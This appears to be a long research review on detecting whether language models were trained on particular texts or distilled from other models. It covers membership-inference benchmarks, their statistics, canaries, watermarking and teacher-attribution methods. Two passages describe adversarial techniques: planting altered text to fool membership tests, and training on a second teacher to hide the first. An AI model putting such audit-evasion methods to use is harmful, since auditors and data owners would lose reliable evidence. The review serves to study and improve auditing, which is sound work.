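A blind classifier's success shows that a benchmark is flawed, but it doesn't show what the other methods were detecting. Maini and colleagues tested this for Min-K% on Pythia, a family of open models with known training data. They replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia pages that Pythia's developers had held out of training, so neither group contained members. Min-K% still separated the older pages from the newer ones with an AUC of about 0.7, roughly its score on the original benchmark. When both groups came from the same period and only one had been used in training, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

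*Excess Separability* (2026) cites two explanations for such weak results. Pretraining goes over a huge corpus only about once, so a single text has little influence. Near-copies also make it unclear which texts count as unseen.

The flawed benchmarks are still in use. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from its loss, and reports an average AUC up to 3.5% higher than earlier methods. But its main results come from WikiMIA and StackMIA, both of which take their members from before 2017 and their non-members from after 2023. Part of the gain may therefore come from better detection of dates.

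### OLMo-Detect

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that controls for these differences. The benchmark uses OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and covers nine kinds of text from pretraining, mid-training and post-training.

1. They took candidate non-members from the same source as the training data, using either a held-out set or the part of the source that OLMo 2's developers had left out.
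2. They split each candidate into 13-grams (runs of 13 tokens) and searched for these in the full training corpus. They discarded the candidate if 20% or more appeared there. An earlier benchmark had allowed an overlap of up to 80%. The average overlap of the remaining non-members was 5.31%.
3. They chose the same number of members, with about the same total length and similar word frequencies. Where dates were available, they matched those too. If the developers had filtered a source by quality, the team took non-members from just below the cutoff and members from just above it.
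4. They ran a blind word-count classifier as a check. Its AUC averaged 0.50 and was within 0.02 of that for every kind of text.

The team then tested 18 methods on four chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The 15 methods that need no labeled examples had an average AUC of 0.58. The table shows the main scores and two methods that require only sending prompts and reading replies.

| Method | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Overall AUC |
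|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Loss (as perplexity) | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Guided instruction (text-only) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Contamination quiz (text-only) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, tied for the highest AUC (0.68) with Sup-CAMIA, which needs labeled examples. Sup-CAMIA is a supervised version of the method in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), which combines many signals from the model's predictions. When Shi and colleagues trained Sup-CAMIA on eight kinds of text and tested it on the ninth, its AUC fell to 0.61. This test is closer to an outsider's position, since an outsider rarely has labeled examples from the developer's own data.

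The kind of text in mid-training data makes it look easiest to detect. The next table shows AUCs averaged over the eight methods that scored at least 0.60 overall.

| Stage | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages | 0.62 |
| Pretraining | Academic papers | 0.50 |
| Pretraining | Web pages about mathematics | 0.57 |
| Pretraining | Python code; Java code | 0.59; 0.64 |
| Mid-training | GSM8K, a set of school math problems | 0.88 |
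| Mid-training | Stack Exchange: mathematics; programming | 0.61; 0.61 |
| Post-training | Example replies: Aya; WildChat | 0.59; 0.62 |
| Post-training | Preference pairs | 0.50 |
| Post-training | Problems for reinforcement learning: GSM8K; MATH | 0.90; 0.74 |

Curated math problems are far easier to detect than anything else, including ordinary writing about mathematics. Excluding them, the averages for the three stages are 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, because the typical web page in the sample appeared nine times in the training corpus and the typical MATH problem only 1.5 times. The result also held for the newer OLMo 3, where the five best methods detected GSM8K with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. With log-probability access, a researcher can therefore get good evidence of whether a developer trained a model on a particular math dataset.

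The best methods did no better than guessing on the preference pairs, which would interest the flattery researcher most. However, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of privacy research, that membership inference works much better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data, and they mention preference data as vulnerable too. They attribute this to fine-tuning datasets being small and models often training on them several times. The two findings could both be right, because OLMo 2's preference pairs appeared only slightly more than once each in its training data, while its example replies appeared about twice each.

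None of the benchmark's 18 methods compares the model with a separate reference model, although this approach is promising. For the preference pairs, a natural reference would be the checkpoint from just before preference optimization, but developers of closed models rarely provide it.

Larger models were somewhat easier to test. The average AUC for methods without labels rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion. This gives little reason to expect these methods to work well on much larger commercial models just because of their size.

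Shi and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the matching, by keeping the non-members for seven kinds of text and replacing the matched members with randomly chosen ones. The largest change in a method's AUC was 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the loss score and fell by 0.31 for zlib. Badly matched controls can therefore either hide real membership or create a false appearance of it, and it is hard to predict which will happen.

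### What an AUC of 0.68 means

We can tell little from an AUC of 0.68 about how well a method works at the low false positive rates needed to support an accusation. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should judge these methods by the share of training examples they identify at false positive rates of 0.1% or less. They found that most earlier methods did poorly by this standard.

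Suppose the scores of members and non-members both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean for members is higher by d. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's then has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. An AUC of 0.68 gives d = 0.66.

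To get a false positive rate of 1%, the researcher must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the non-members' mean. This is 2.33 − 0.66 = 1.67 standard deviations above the members' mean, so only about 5% of members score that high.

| AUC | Members found at a 5% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (average method) | 9% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.68 (best methods) | 16% | 5% | 0.8% |
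| 0.90 (GSM8K in reinforcement learning) | 57% | 30% | 10% |

If a researcher tests 10,000 texts and the developer trained on 100 of them, a method with an AUC of 0.68 and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 5 of those 100 texts and 99 of the other 9,900. About 95% of the flagged texts would not have been in the training data.

Real scores may not follow this statistical model. If the language model has memorized a few texts almost word for word, those texts will have extreme scores, and the test will find more members at strict thresholds than the table shows. The AUC of 0.68 is also an average over very different kinds of text, so a researcher should look for the AUC on material similar to the texts in question.

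### Pooling many texts

Researchers often want to know whether a whole source, such as a publisher's books or a set of dialogues, was in the training data. This is easier than testing a single text, because averaging over many texts makes a weak signal clearer.

Suppose the researcher scores n suspect texts and n control texts that the model can't have seen. In the simple model above, the difference between the two average scores has an expected value of d and a standard error of √(2/n). The expected z-score, or number of standard errors from zero, is therefore d√(n/2), which equals Φ⁻¹(AUC) × √n. A z-score above 2.33 is significant at the 1% level.

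The same formula applies whether the AUC comes from membership or from badly matched controls. The table compares two cases. In the first, the signal is real and the AUC is 0.59, zlib's average on OLMo 2's pretraining data. In the second, the developer used none of the texts, but the controls are slightly harder to predict, which alone produces an AUC of 0.55.

| Texts in each group | Expected z-score: real membership, AUC 0.59 | Expected z-score: no membership, biased controls, AUC 0.55 |
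|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 22.8 | 12.6 |

With 1,000 texts in each group, the test would give a p-value of about 0.00004 even if the developer hadn't trained on any of them. Adding texts makes this false result look more certain, so with 10,000 in each group, even an AUC of 0.52 would give a z-score of 5. OLMo-Detect's blind check can't rule out a mismatch this small, because the AUC for a group of 150 texts has a standard error of about 0.03.

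The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent. Passages from the same book share an author and a subject, so if a thousand passages come from only ten books, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Maini and colleagues turned the idea of pooling into a procedure called dataset inference.

1. The data owner supplies the suspect texts, along with similar texts that were never public, such as unpublished drafts.
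2. The examiner computes many membership scores for every text and splits each group in half.
3. Using the first halves, the examiner fits a linear model that learns which scores best separate the two groups.
4. The examiner applies this model to the second halves and uses a t-test to compare the results.

"LLM Dataset Inference" (Maini et al., 2024) tested its method on Pythia, which was trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Comparing training texts with held-out texts gave a p-value below 0.1 for every subset of the Pile. Comparing two held-out groups always gave a p-value above 0.5, so there were no false positives. The procedure needed about 1,000 texts. A threshold of 0.1 is too lenient for an accusation, since a valid test would falsely accuse one innocent developer in ten.

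These results rely on a random split between training and held-out texts. An outsider testing a commercial model rarely has one, and the linear model in step 3 will learn any difference between the two groups, including differences in date or editing. The researcher should run a blind classifier on the same texts and repeat the procedure on an older model that could not have seen either group. If the older model gives a significant result too, the groups are badly matched.

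### Text-only tests for closed models

A researcher without access to log-probabilities can still check whether a model reproduces or recognizes a text. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) test for reproduction by giving the model the start of a document, sampling several continuations, and measuring how closely each one matches the real ending.

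One measure, coverage, is the share of words in the real ending that fall within runs of at least L words that also appear in the model's continuation. If the ending has 100 words and the continuation reproduces two separate runs from it, one of 12 words and one of 8, coverage is 20% for L = 5. A model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage by chance, so the researcher can take the highest score among the samples, and more samples tend to improve accuracy.

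On WikiMIA, coverage had an AUC of 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Instruct, compared with 0.55 and 0.54 for DE-COP. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that WikiMIA's dates may inflate such results, but WikiMIA is one of the few benchmarks anyone can use with closed OpenAI models. They also built a harder variant that compares old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries. This removes most differences in topic, but edits made in 2024 can still mention recent events.

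They also found newer models such as GPT-4o harder to test, and suggest that privacy protections may be improving. If so, low coverage is weak evidence that a developer did not use a text, because post-training may have taught the model not to reproduce text it learned.

DE-COP tests whether a model can pick out an original passage from a list that also contains paraphrases of it. With three paraphrases, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a much higher rate suggests that the model was trained on the original. But a model may also pick the original because published prose reads differently from a machine's paraphrase. The researcher therefore needs control passages from books that can't have been in the training data, usually newer ones. Das and colleagues expected DE-COP's book benchmark to share BookMIA's flaws because it extends that dataset.

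Researchers have also used DE-COP on books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. The choice of controls is especially important for these books because newer ones often cover newer software, and a model may identify a passage more easily just because its training data included other material about the product. Testing an older model that predates all the books would help to distinguish this effect from training on the books themselves.

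The quiz in OLMo-Detect, which also works from text alone, had an AUC of 0.49 on matched data with known membership. That is about chance, which is a reason for caution about this kind of test.

### Why a membership score can't prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better scores would not solve the problem. Their concern is a data owner who wants to convince a judge that a developer used a particular text. To do so, the owner has to show that the result would be very unlikely if the developer had not used it. In their notation, the false positive rate is

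FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], with f trained on D₀

where x is the text, T is the score, S is the range of scores that counts as positive, and D₀ is the developer's training data without x. Measuring this rate means training the model many times on D₀. An outsider doesn't know what D₀ contains or how the developer trained the model, and could not afford the training anyway. Zhang and colleagues reject three common substitutes.

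Newer texts used as controls differ from the suspect text in date and subject, as the blind classifiers showed. They also measure how often the test wrongly flags different texts for one model, whereas the false positive rate is how often it would wrongly flag the suspect text across possible models trained without it. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would happen to predict it well, but none would predict the control articles well. The controls would give a false positive rate of zero, when the real rate for that article is 50%.

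Comparing texts from just before the training cutoff with texts from just after it reduces the difference in dates, but it can only test a narrow range of texts. The developer may have collected a source long before the official cutoff, in which case none of the earlier texts from that source would be in the training data. Developers may also use some data from after the cutoff, so some of the later texts may be in the training data too.

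Dataset inference uses unpublished versions of a text, such as drafts, as controls. But drafts usually differ in quality from the published version, and publication leads other people to write about the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. A model whose developer had removed every excerpt of the books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because it would have been trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books.

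The argument is strongest for accusations against a single developer, where the false positive rate has to be low and known. A researcher comparing training recipes may accept weaker evidence, such as a positive result that disappears when the test is repeated on an older model. But the error rate of such evidence is unknown, so the researcher can't claim one. Outside information sometimes settles the question. For example, court records later confirmed some developers' training sources.

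### Designs with a known false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues accept three designs, two of which require preparation before the developer collects the data.

**Random canaries.** A canary is a meaningless string that the data owner hides in a text, such as a random nine-digit number in the code of a news page. The owner compares the model's loss on the real number with its loss on other numbers the owner could have chosen. If the developer did not use the page, the real number's loss is equally likely to have any rank among the N candidates, so the chance that it is among the k lowest is at most k/N. With 999 alternatives, a test that requires the real number to have the lowest loss has a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. This holds for any model and training method, provided the owner chose the number at random and nobody copied it elsewhere. The string must be useless to readers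 so that publishing it doesn't affect other pages.

A text's owner can **watermark** it by using a secret random key to favor some words over others throughout, then later test whether a model's outputs show the same preference. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that the signal is detectable even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. *LexiMark* (2025) proposes a related scheme based on word substitutions. To find out how many texts a reliable test needs, the paper pooled between 2 and 100 records from each group and compared the scores with a t-test.

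**Verbatim extraction.** A model is very unlikely to produce a long and unusual passage word for word by chance. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate false positive rate of |P|/|U|, where |P| is the number of prompts the researcher could try and |U| is the number of plausible continuations. If each of 50 tokens had two equally plausible options, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, continuations, and the chance of a match after a thousand prompts would be about one in a trillion. This is only an illustration, because real continuations are not equally likely. The studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed reported no false positives.

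Verbatim extraction is the most useful of the three for an outsider, because it needs only the model's text output and works on data that nobody prepared in advance. It has worked on commercial models. For example, ChatGPT reproduced part of a *New York Times* article, and the newspaper used the output as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Du and colleagues report that researchers have also recovered excerpts of copyrighted books from open-weight models.

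A match between a model's output and a passage suggests that the passage was in the training data, but it doesn't show which copy the developer used, since a famous passage may appear on many websites. The researcher also has to make sure that the model didn't retrieve the text through web search. Because models can recite only a small part of their training data, failing to extract a text is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

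### What counts as a member

All these tests assume a clear line between texts in the training data and texts outside it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that methods often flag texts that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. An accused developer could use these errors to discredit the auditor. Some researchers therefore prefer a looser definition of membership, which counts a text as a member if the training data contains a close neighbor, such as a paraphrase or a text that shares a long phrase with it.

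*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tests are still unreliable under the looser definition, because someone can plant text that misleads them. To create a false positive, the attacker takes a real neighbor of the target text and changes it token by token until it no longer counts as a neighbor but still has a similar effect on the model. To hide a real member, the attacker replaces its neighbors with altered texts that still count as neighbors but barely affect the score. Anyone who can edit a public website could attempt this without the developer's knowledge.

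The paper tested the attack by fine-tuning Pythia models on 100,000 background texts and 500 target texts. Two texts counted as neighbors if they shared a run of seven tokens. Under this definition, the reference score had the highest AUC of the five scores on one dataset before the attack, at 0.647. After the attack its AUC was 0.089, so the test usually ranked non-members above members. The paper also proves that if the planted text imitates its starting point perfectly, any advantage a test has over guessing on clean data becomes an equal or larger disadvantage under attack. This trade-off explains the result.

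Dataset inference is also vulnerable to the attack, even though it pools scores across a whole source, which should make an error on one text matter less. In the same experiment, it worked well on clean data, with p-values of 0.007 for members and 0.952 for non-members. After the attack, the p-values were 0.999 for members and less than 0.001 for non-members, so anyone relying on the test would clear a developer that had used the data and accuse one that had not. Pooling can't help when the attack pushes all the individual scores in the wrong direction.

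The attack was a worst case, tested only on fine-tuning, that changed the data around every target text and used ten planted texts for each false positive. Few people would have reason to plant misleading text around a collection of flattering dialogues, so mismatched controls are probably a greater danger for the flattery researcher. The looser definition may suit that researcher better, since a model could learn to flatter from paraphrased dialogues as well as from the originals. But a positive result would then identify only a type of data, which several public collections might contain.

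## Testing whether a model was trained on another model's outputs

Membership inference requires the researcher to guess which texts a developer used. A distillation test avoids this because the suspected teacher can produce new answers in much the same style as any the developer collected. The researcher can then check whether the suspected student has picked up that style. Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that students inherit enough of their teacher's style for a classifier to tell two teachers' students apart. Identifying the teacher is harder, because other models may write in similar ways and the real teacher may not be among the candidates.

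### Comparing a student with an earlier checkpoint

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the reference score from membership inference. The reference model is an earlier checkpoint of the suspected student, or an older model from the same family. The method finds the candidate teacher whose text the student predicts better than the reference model does.

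1. Collect about 200 public prompts. The developer's own prompts are usually unknown, so the team used two sets of mathematics problems, s1 and OpenMathInstruct-2.
2. Have every candidate teacher answer the prompts, and cut each answer to 2,048 tokens so that length matters less.
3. Compute the average loss per token on each answer y, once under the student, L(y), and once under the reference, L′(y).
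4. Score each answer as L′(y) − L(y). A higher score means that the student predicts the answer better than the reference does.
5. Average the scores for each teacher. The teacher with the highest average is the best match.

Suppose the student's loss is 0.40 on teacher A's answers and 0.50 on teacher B's, while the reference's losses are 0.45 and 0.80. Subtracting the student's loss from the reference's gives scores of 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B, so B is the more likely teacher. The student's loss is lower on A's answers, but so is the reference's.

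This test requires log-probabilities from the student and the reference, but only text from the teachers. A researcher can therefore test an open-weight student against closed teachers, but can't test a closed student that returns only text.

The team first tried the method on students it had trained itself. It made each student by fine-tuning one of four small models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters) on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students whose math scores improved. Gemma 3 27B was a fourth candidate teacher. The table shows how often each score identified the right teacher.

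| Score | Students of Llama 3.3 70B | Students of Qwen3-8B | Students of GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Student's loss alone | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Zlib | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Reference score | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zlib identified the correct teacher for every student trained on Llama's outputs but got all the other students wrong, so it may have favored Llama's text every time. The reference score also worked when the team replaced the math prompts with coding prompts. In a separate run, it identified the correct teacher after a student had trained on only 32 answers.

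Rawat and colleagues then tested seven public models whose teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. DeepSeek had made six of them from Qwen and Llama models, and the seventh, s1.1-32B, came from a separate project. Out of ten candidate teachers, the method ranked R1 first for all seven models on both prompt sets.

One of these 14 results is weaker than it looks, because the training data for s1.1-32B contains every s1 test prompt, paired with an R1 response (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*). The s1 result for this model therefore doesn't show that the method works on new prompts. The other prompt set also gave the right answer for this model, but by a much smaller margin.

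### Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher

Ranking the candidates always produces a winner, even if the student learned from none of them. Rawat and colleagues therefore measure the margin δ between the two highest average scores, which should be large if the true teacher is among the candidates. The test reports distillation only if δ is significantly above a threshold τ, which they fit on models whose teachers they know.

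Let d be the difference between the top two candidates' scores on one prompt, and s its standard deviation over N prompts. The test statistic is

t = (δ − τ) / (s/√N)

With δ = 0.15, τ = 0.067, s = 0.3 and N = 200, t is 3.9 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.00006. The winner was the best of several candidates, so the test multiplies the p-value by the number of rivals, which gives about 0.0006 with ten candidates. If the differences aren't normally distributed, a rank-based test replaces the t-test. The result counts only if both prompt sets give a significant margin for the same teacher.

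The test compares the margin with τ instead of zero because, with 200 prompts, even a negligible margin can be significantly above zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and thresholds transferred badly. The next table shows how often the margin fell on the correct side of τ. The team tested each student on both prompt sets, once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

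| How the team set the threshold | Models tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| On the same 19 students | 19 controlled students | 85.5% (65 of 76) |
| On students with other base models | 19 controlled students | 82.9% (63 of 76) |
| On students of other teachers | 19 controlled students | 60.5% (46 of 76) |
| On the 19 controlled students | 7 students of R1 | 53.6% (15 of 28) |
| On the other six students of R1 | 7 students of R1 | 92.9% (26 of 28) |

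A threshold fitted on the controlled students was almost useless on the public models, apparently because the public models' margins were large even with R1 removed. The size of the margin depends mostly on the teacher. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't write out long reasoning, and its seven students had such small margins that the full test detected only one. When a student's teacher had not been used to fit the threshold and was missing from the candidates, the test wrongly identified a candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

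The best result, 92.9%, requires six known students of the suspected teacher. A researcher who suspects that the teacher is a new closed model may not have any known students, and would have to train some first.

### Missing reasoning, unusual instructions and unsuitable references

When the team removed R1's reasoning and scored only its final answers, identification of the public students fell from 100% to zero. R1's responses to the s1 prompts averaged 5,086 words, of which only 284 were the final answer. The students had learned to produce long reasoning, so a short answer with no reasoning before it was probably unlike anything they had learned from R1.

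This seriously limits the method in the most disputed cases. Developers of closed reasoning models often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, as OpenAI does for o1. The method can therefore miss a closed teacher if the student wasn't trained on its full reasoning or if the researcher can't collect that reasoning.

Instructions that change the teacher's style also make it harder to identify. Rawat and colleagues had Llama 3.3 write the students' training answers using a special template, which they did not use in the test. The method identified the teacher for only two of four students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's own replies before it answered raised this to three.

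The reference model must also resemble the student. For a Llama chat model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's outputs, accuracy was 100% with an earlier chat model as the reference and 0% with a base model. The team did not determine which model, if either, the test would identify when a developer has one model generate the answers and another rewrite them.

### Unusual characters in o1's text

Rawat and colleagues found another trace specific to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which often use characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. They made a second version of each o1 answer that replaced these characters with codes, so that a bullet point became "\u2022". For each version, they subtracted the reference's loss from the student's, then measured how much higher the result was with the codes. A student of o1 should have learned to predict the original characters, so this difference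 should be positive.

| Models | Gap |
|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's answers | +0.057 to +0.073 |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat version | +0.037 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat and base versions | +0.007 each |
| Gemma 2 9B, base version | +0.002 |
| Four Llama models | −0.008 to +0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | −0.073 |

All four students had significant gaps, but so did the three Gemma 3 models, which the team had no reason to think were students of o1. The team therefore relies on the size of the gap and treats the signal as a reason to investigate further.

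Even the size of the gap is weak evidence. The lowest confidence limit for a student was 0.048, barely above the highest for a Gemma model, 0.047. The Gemma 2 chat model's gap was as large as any student's, though in the opposite direction, so ordinary changes between generations of a model can shift this measure as much as training on o1's outputs does. The four students were also easier to test than a real suspect would be, because the team compared them with the exact models it had started from.

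### Grammatical patterns in plain text

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) proposes a method that needs only text to identify a student model's teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on. The method replaces words with their parts of speech and looks for recurring sequences. "Let me start" and "let me check" both become verb, pronoun, verb. These sequences were more informative about the teacher than the presence of individual words. The method trains a classifier on responses from candidate teachers and uses it to assign the student's responses to one of them, so it has no built-in way to indicate that the teacher is not among the candidates.

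Jang and colleagues turned the same patterns into a method called SCOUT, which needs no classifier, probabilities or earlier checkpoint.

1. Give the same prompts, usually 200, to the suspected student and all candidate teachers.
2. Tag the words in the first 2,000 characters of each response, and count every sequence of three, four or five tags.
3. Average each candidate's counts into a profile, and discard the 15% of patterns whose frequency differs least between candidates.
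4. Measure the distance between each student response and each profile, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their counts.
5. Adjust the distances for how close the candidates are to each other, and choose the candidate with the lowest adjusted score.

The adjusted score for candidate T is the average over prompts of

(d(S, T) − μ(T)) / σ(T)

Here d(S, T) is the distance from the student's response to T's profile, μ(T) is the average distance from the other candidates' responses to the same prompt, and σ(T) is the spread of those distances over all prompts.

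Suppose a student's distance is 0.40 from A and 0.45 from B. The other candidates average 0.42 from A with a spread of 0.05, and 0.60 from B with a spread of 0.10. The score is −0.4 for A and −1.5 for B. The student is closer to A, but the other candidates are about as close to A, whereas the student is unusually close to B. This adjustment addresses a problem with the leave-one-out classifier, which could assign a model's text to ChatGPT just because ChatGPT had the most ordinary style.

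The adjustment is the same for every student, so it can't remove a similarity specific to one student and one candidate. If both started from the same base model, for example, they may share patterns in their outputs that neither learned from the other.

### Students that have had further training

Developers rarely release a model straight after distillation, so Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that other groups had built from two models DeepSeek distilled from R1. Ten had been trained further with reinforcement learning or self-play but no more R1 text, and two had been trained on more R1 responses. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1 from among ten candidates, using two prompt sets of each kind.

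| Method | Math prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Reference score, base model from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Reference score, R1 student as reference | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Language model as judge (Solar Pro 4) | 12 and 12 | 1 and 1 |

The reference method fell to 3 of 12 because the wrong reference cancels the signal. Suppose the original base model has a loss of 0.80 on R1's text, its R1 student 0.51, and the later model 0.50. The later model has improved by 0.30 over the base model but by only 0.01 over the R1 student, because the student had already learned from R1. An outsider who picks the most recent earlier checkpoint as the reference can easily make this mistake without knowing it.

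SCOUT also correctly matched the two base models to candidates other than R1, so it wasn't choosing R1 every time. But all 12 models descend from the same two students of a single teacher with a distinctive style, which makes this a much narrower test than one with 12 unrelated models. The test was also closed-set, with R1 always among the candidates.

The method's success depends heavily on which other models are candidates. Jang and colleagues tested seven students of R1, each time adding the other six students to the list of possible teachers. SCOUT's correct answers fell from seven to one, and every other text-only method tested also got one. The reference method still got six when given the right earlier checkpoint. When a text-only method picks R1, a cautious reading is that the student learned from R1 or a closely related model.

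The traces can survive several stages of training. In 13 families of public models with documented teachers, SCOUT's measure of closeness to the teacher stayed above its starting value at every later checkpoint, through preference optimization and reinforcement learning. In Dream-7B, whose instruction data included text from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the measure rose for both teachers. These measurements used the known teacher and the model's starting point, so they don't show that an outsider could have found the traces.

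### When SCOUT names no teacher

SCOUT can decline to name a teacher if the best candidate doesn't beat the runner-up by enough. Jang and colleagues tested this on students that had just been fine-tuned, using thresholds fitted on students with other base models. They counted a detection only if SCOUT gave the right answer on both prompt sets.

| Method and type of student | Teacher found when present | False accusation when teacher absent |
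|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, math | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT, conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Reference method, math | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Reference method, conversation | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

SCOUT also made no false accusations when the threshold came from students of other teachers, although its share of correct decisions on individual prompt sets fell from 97% to 76% in math. But zero errors in 19 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The team also did not test whether SCOUT abstains correctly on models that had received further training, as most commercial models have.

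An abstention is not evidence that a model wasn't trained on another model's outputs. The real teacher may be missing from the list of candidates, or later training may have hidden its traces. Jang and colleagues showed that later training can have this effect by fine-tuning students again on 800 responses from a different teacher. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of 36 cases after 40 responses (5% of the second round), and in all 36 from 200 responses (25%) onward.

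In a second experiment, the team removed the new teacher from the candidates to see whether SCOUT would identify the old one instead. It did in all 18 cases after 2% of the second round, but in only 6 of 18 at the end, the rate expected from guessing among three candidates. A developer could therefore hide a teacher by training on a second one, without necessarily making the model worse. Median accuracy on two math benchmarks rose by 14 percentage points when the second teacher was stronger than the first and fell by 11 to 14 points when it was weaker.

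The total variation distance between the output distributions of two possible training histories limits how well any text-only test can tell them apart. If both histories produce the same distribution of text, no test can do better than chance. This doesn't show that further training makes histories indistinguishable in practice, but an auditor has no direct way to rule that out.

### Testing final answers alone

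*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a method that works even when a teacher's reasoning is hidden. It starts with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trains a small set of additional weights for each candidate family of models. This produces one version that is good at predicting GPT's text, one for Claude's and one for Gemini's.

To test a suspected student, the researcher measures how much better each version predicts the student's text than the unmodified Qwen model does. Some versions may do well on almost any machine-written text, so ATLAS standardizes the scores using texts from Mistral and Llama models. It assigns each text to the family with the highest score. It also records a rejection if no version predicts the text better than the unmodified model.

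The team tried this on six public students whose makers had named the teacher.

| Student's base model | Teacher | Texts assigned to the teacher's family | Texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 | 87.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 76.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0% | 0.6% |
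| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 1.5% |

ATLAS ranked the correct teacher family first for all six students, even though it scored only their final answers. It matched two students with the same base model, Qwen3-8B, to different families, which suggests that it was detecting the teacher and not the base. Six correct matches among three families are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how often the method would wrongly match a model that had learned from none of them.

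Ko and colleagues also ran ATLAS on commercial and open-weight models with no documented teacher. It assigned 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo's texts to Claude, along with 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM-5.2's. It assigned 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts and 92.2% of Grok 4.7's to GPT. The team presents these results as resemblances and does not assume that any distillation took place.

That caution is justified, because ATLAS tends to mistake unfamiliar models for Claude. The team trained a five-family version on an older model from each family and tested it on newer ones. It assigned 32.5% of the newer Gemini models' texts to Claude, and 52.5% when the subject matter was also new. These errors don't show that Gemini models were trained on Claude's outputs, and the results for Kimi and GLM may not show it for those models either. Desai and colleagues' detectors also tended to default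 to Claude, though they did find specific Claude traits in newer versions of Kimi and GLM.

ATLAS rejected at most 1.5% of the texts from the deployed models, but 68.2% and 74.6% of those from Falcon3-7B and Granite 3.0 8B, two models with no reported distillation from these families. Distillation may not explain this gap, because the two comparison models are older and much smaller. Newer models might all resemble GPT, Claude and Gemini more closely, whether or not their developers trained on those models' outputs.

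### Three disputed models

Rawat and colleagues applied their method to three models whose developers had not disclosed such teachers.

| Suspected student | Reference | Candidates at or near the top | Unicode gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | +0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | +0.831 |

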